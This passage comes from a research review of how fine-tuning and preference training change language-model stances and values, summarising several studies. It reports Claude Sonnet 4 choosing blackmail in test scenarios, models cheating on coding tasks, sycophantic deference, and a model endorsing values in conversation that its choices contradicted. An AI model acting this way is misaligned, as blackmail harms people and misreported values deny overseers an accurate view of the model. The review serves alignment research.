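To test this explanation, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response supporting a position and one opposing it. One version labelled the supporting response as preferred, and the other reversed the labels. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in Llama 3 3B after supervised training on WildChat.

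| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference training can change stances when the preferences are about stances. A rise of 0.90 in probability requires the log-odds to increase by at least 5.9 nats, whatever the starting probability. DPO can produce an increase that large in one run because, when the pairs always favour the same side, the gap between its fitted scores grows without limit.

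Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already tends to take and moves it only partway towards others. The log-odds calculation predicts this pattern without assuming any special resistance to unfamiliar stances, and SimPO's results fit the prediction well. DPO's results are mixed. On average across all 11 topics, Llama 3 3B moved further towards opposition than towards support (0.49 against 0.42), while Qwen 3 4B moved about half as far towards opposition as towards support (0.23 against 0.44).

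The differences between methods are hard to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small changes to its KL penalty, but PPO's penalty weight was 0.05, half of DPO's. DPO's learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move in each training step, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, and this may explain much of the gap. They also report that a heavier penalty reduced PPO's drift, as the exact formula predicts, but increased DPO's. A heavier penalty could not increase drift in an exact round of DPO, so the DPO runs were probably far from the exact solution.

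Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar role for supervised training in much larger models. They applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through stages such as reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly in ethical dilemmas, on harmful requests, and in a programming task where they could cheat. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

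It doesn't hold for every trait. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to see when it learned to give way to users. In the version trained for conversation, the pattern of questions on which it deferred to a user's opinion formed mainly during DPO, while its pattern of backing down when challenged formed mainly during supervised training. In the version trained for explicit reasoning, both patterns formed during supervised training.

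### Effects on prompts outside the training data

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic texts about compassion for animals, then fine-tuned copies on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or coding. Neither dataset was meant to teach anything about animals. On 30 English questions about animal welfare, the model scored 60.2% before fine-tuning, 35.7% after helpfulness training and 65.2% after coding training. The fall after helpfulness training is too large to be chance, but the rise after coding training could be. Helpfulness training also lowered scores on questions in other languages, from 38.6% to 22.9%, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

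If the model's policy were a table, the scores would have changed only where the fine-tuning prompts matched the test questions. A developer who checked only the helpfulness prompts would have no reason to suspect that the model's attitude to animals had changed.

Transfer can also be beneficial. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) reports an experiment at OpenAI in which 5% of the reinforcement learning data consisted of health conversations, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. The comparison model was trained on standard data with the same amount of computation. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. It scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the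 comparison model.

In a related run, Jagadeesh and colleagues used conversations from many fields. Rewarding beneficial traits significantly improved results on 7 of 10 representative evaluations, but rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations improved results on none. Multiplicative weights helps explain this contrast, because payoffs determine which responses gain probability, but it does not explain why rewarding careful medical answers would reduce cheating in code.

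The reasons given in a training response can matter more than the action it describes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional scenarios that tempted it to do so. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. A set of just 3 million tokens, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the larger set even though its scenarios were quite different from the test scenarios.

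In the theory, a refusal with reasons and a refusal without them are different responses. If both earn the same payoff, the theory treats them alike and gives no reason to expect one to affect responses to other prompts more than the other.

Models fine-tuned on identical answers can still end up with different motives. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One model first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who seek the lowest cost, with 190 million tokens in each set. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and cost always favoured the same crew.

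On new cases where the two aims conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the cost model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The models' answers to the fine-tuning prompts would not have revealed this difference.

The earlier documents had less effect on rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples clearly favoured the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. These experiments used an artificial task and mostly one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

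### How easily later training reverses earlier training

Baines and colleagues also replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite aim. The charter model then followed the charter 13% of the time instead of 90%, and the cost model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time instead of 92%.

Multiplicative weights can make sense of this if we treat the two motives, rather than individual responses, as the options. The ambiguous examples give both motives the same payoff, so only the 164 conflicting examples change the motives' relative probabilities. But this is an analogy, because nobody knows how to list a network's possible motives or measure their starting probabilities. Under multiplicative weights, equally strong payoffs should also shift the log-odds equally in both directions, but the shifts here were 4.1 nats away from the charter and 2.6 nats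 away from the lowest cost.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, which were either favourable film reviews or safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 to 2,000 negative examples, which were unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers. Models with more positive training were better before the negative training, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline eventually slowed in all the models.

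Multiplicative weights correctly predicts that negative training reverses positive training, but not which model ends up more positive. The same negative training should subtract the same log-odds from every model. Subtracting 2 nats takes one model from 99% positive to 93%, and another from 90% to 55%, so the model with more positive training should fall more slowly and stay more positive. Ji and colleagues used supervised training, in which examples that a model finds unlikely cause larger updates. That could explain why the model with more positive training fell faster, but not why it ended up less positive than the other.

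Their explanation is that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. They analyse training as data compression and prove, in a simplified setting, that new data disrupts what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning, so new data should disrupt the effects of fine-tuning more. Consistent with this, the initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. In the multiplicative-weights formula, pretraining matters only through the starting probabilities, so if two models have the same probabilities, more pretraining cannot make fine-tuning easier to reverse in one of them.

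A separate experiment by Ji and colleagues is less convincing. They saved three checkpoints from a supervised run and trained them on one another's outputs. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower loss than the reverse. They interpret this as evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. But loss also depends on how predictable the outputs are, and some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

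Some trained behaviour resists reversal. Jagadeesh and colleagues took a model trained on beneficial traits in many fields and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, fine-tuned both to give bad medical advice, and compared how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
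| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training still worked on medical questions, as multiplicative weights predicts, but its effects spread much less to other subjects. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of it might limit the spread in this way.

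Reversal can also be easier in one direction than in the other. *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (2026) studied how far models go beyond what a user asks for. Further training easily corrected models that did too much, but only partly corrected models that had first been trained to do the minimum. Since the corrective training differed between the two cases, this is weak evidence against the prediction that exactly opposite payoffs cancel.

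The order of training can matter too. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral 7B with DPO, using a penalty weight of 0.01 for 200 steps in some runs, and 0.02 for 200 steps followed by 0.01 for another 200 in others. If both kinds of run used the same reference policy, exact training would end at the same policy. But the average margin by which the model preferred correct answers to logic questions was +0.29 for the short runs and −0.12 for the long ones. The test had only three logic questions and five runs of each kind, and it measured reasoning, not values. Still, it shows that the final training objective may not determine where a network ends up.

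### Behaviour and what the network retains

There is still a good case for describing fine-tuning by response probabilities. Users encounter only a model's behaviour, and developers reward that behaviour. The multiplicative-weights reading explains, without assuming anything about what a network believes or wants, why preference pairs in which both responses take the same stance hardly change the model's stance, and why rare stances need stronger training.

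Models' self-reports about their values can be misleading. After training on the 164 conflicting examples, the charter model of Baines and colleagues usually did not follow the charter when assigning crews, but endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. *Open Character Training* (2025) infers a model's character from its choices rather than its self-reports. Treating values as response probabilities would also reveal the contradiction, provided the test included both conversations and crew assignments.

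Response probabilities don't capture what a network has learned if it doesn't affect its current responses. In the theory, the current policy is all that matters for the next round, so two models with the same policy should respond identically to the same training. But networks with similar outputs can differ internally, and later training may reveal the difference.

Several studies have found that internal features outlast changes in behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions found early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B could still be used to strengthen the same traits in the fully trained model. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits, and most of the suppression occurred during DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models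 with their post-trained versions and concluded that post-training changes how models use the information they represent.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) measured forgetting in small transformers pretrained on an artificial grammar. The researchers removed some of the grammar's rules and fine-tuned the models on the sequences that remained. The models soon stopped producing patterns from the removed rules, but their internal representations of those patterns deteriorated only after much longer training. If a network still represents an old behaviour, restoring that behaviour may take much less training than multiplicative weights would predict from its low probability.
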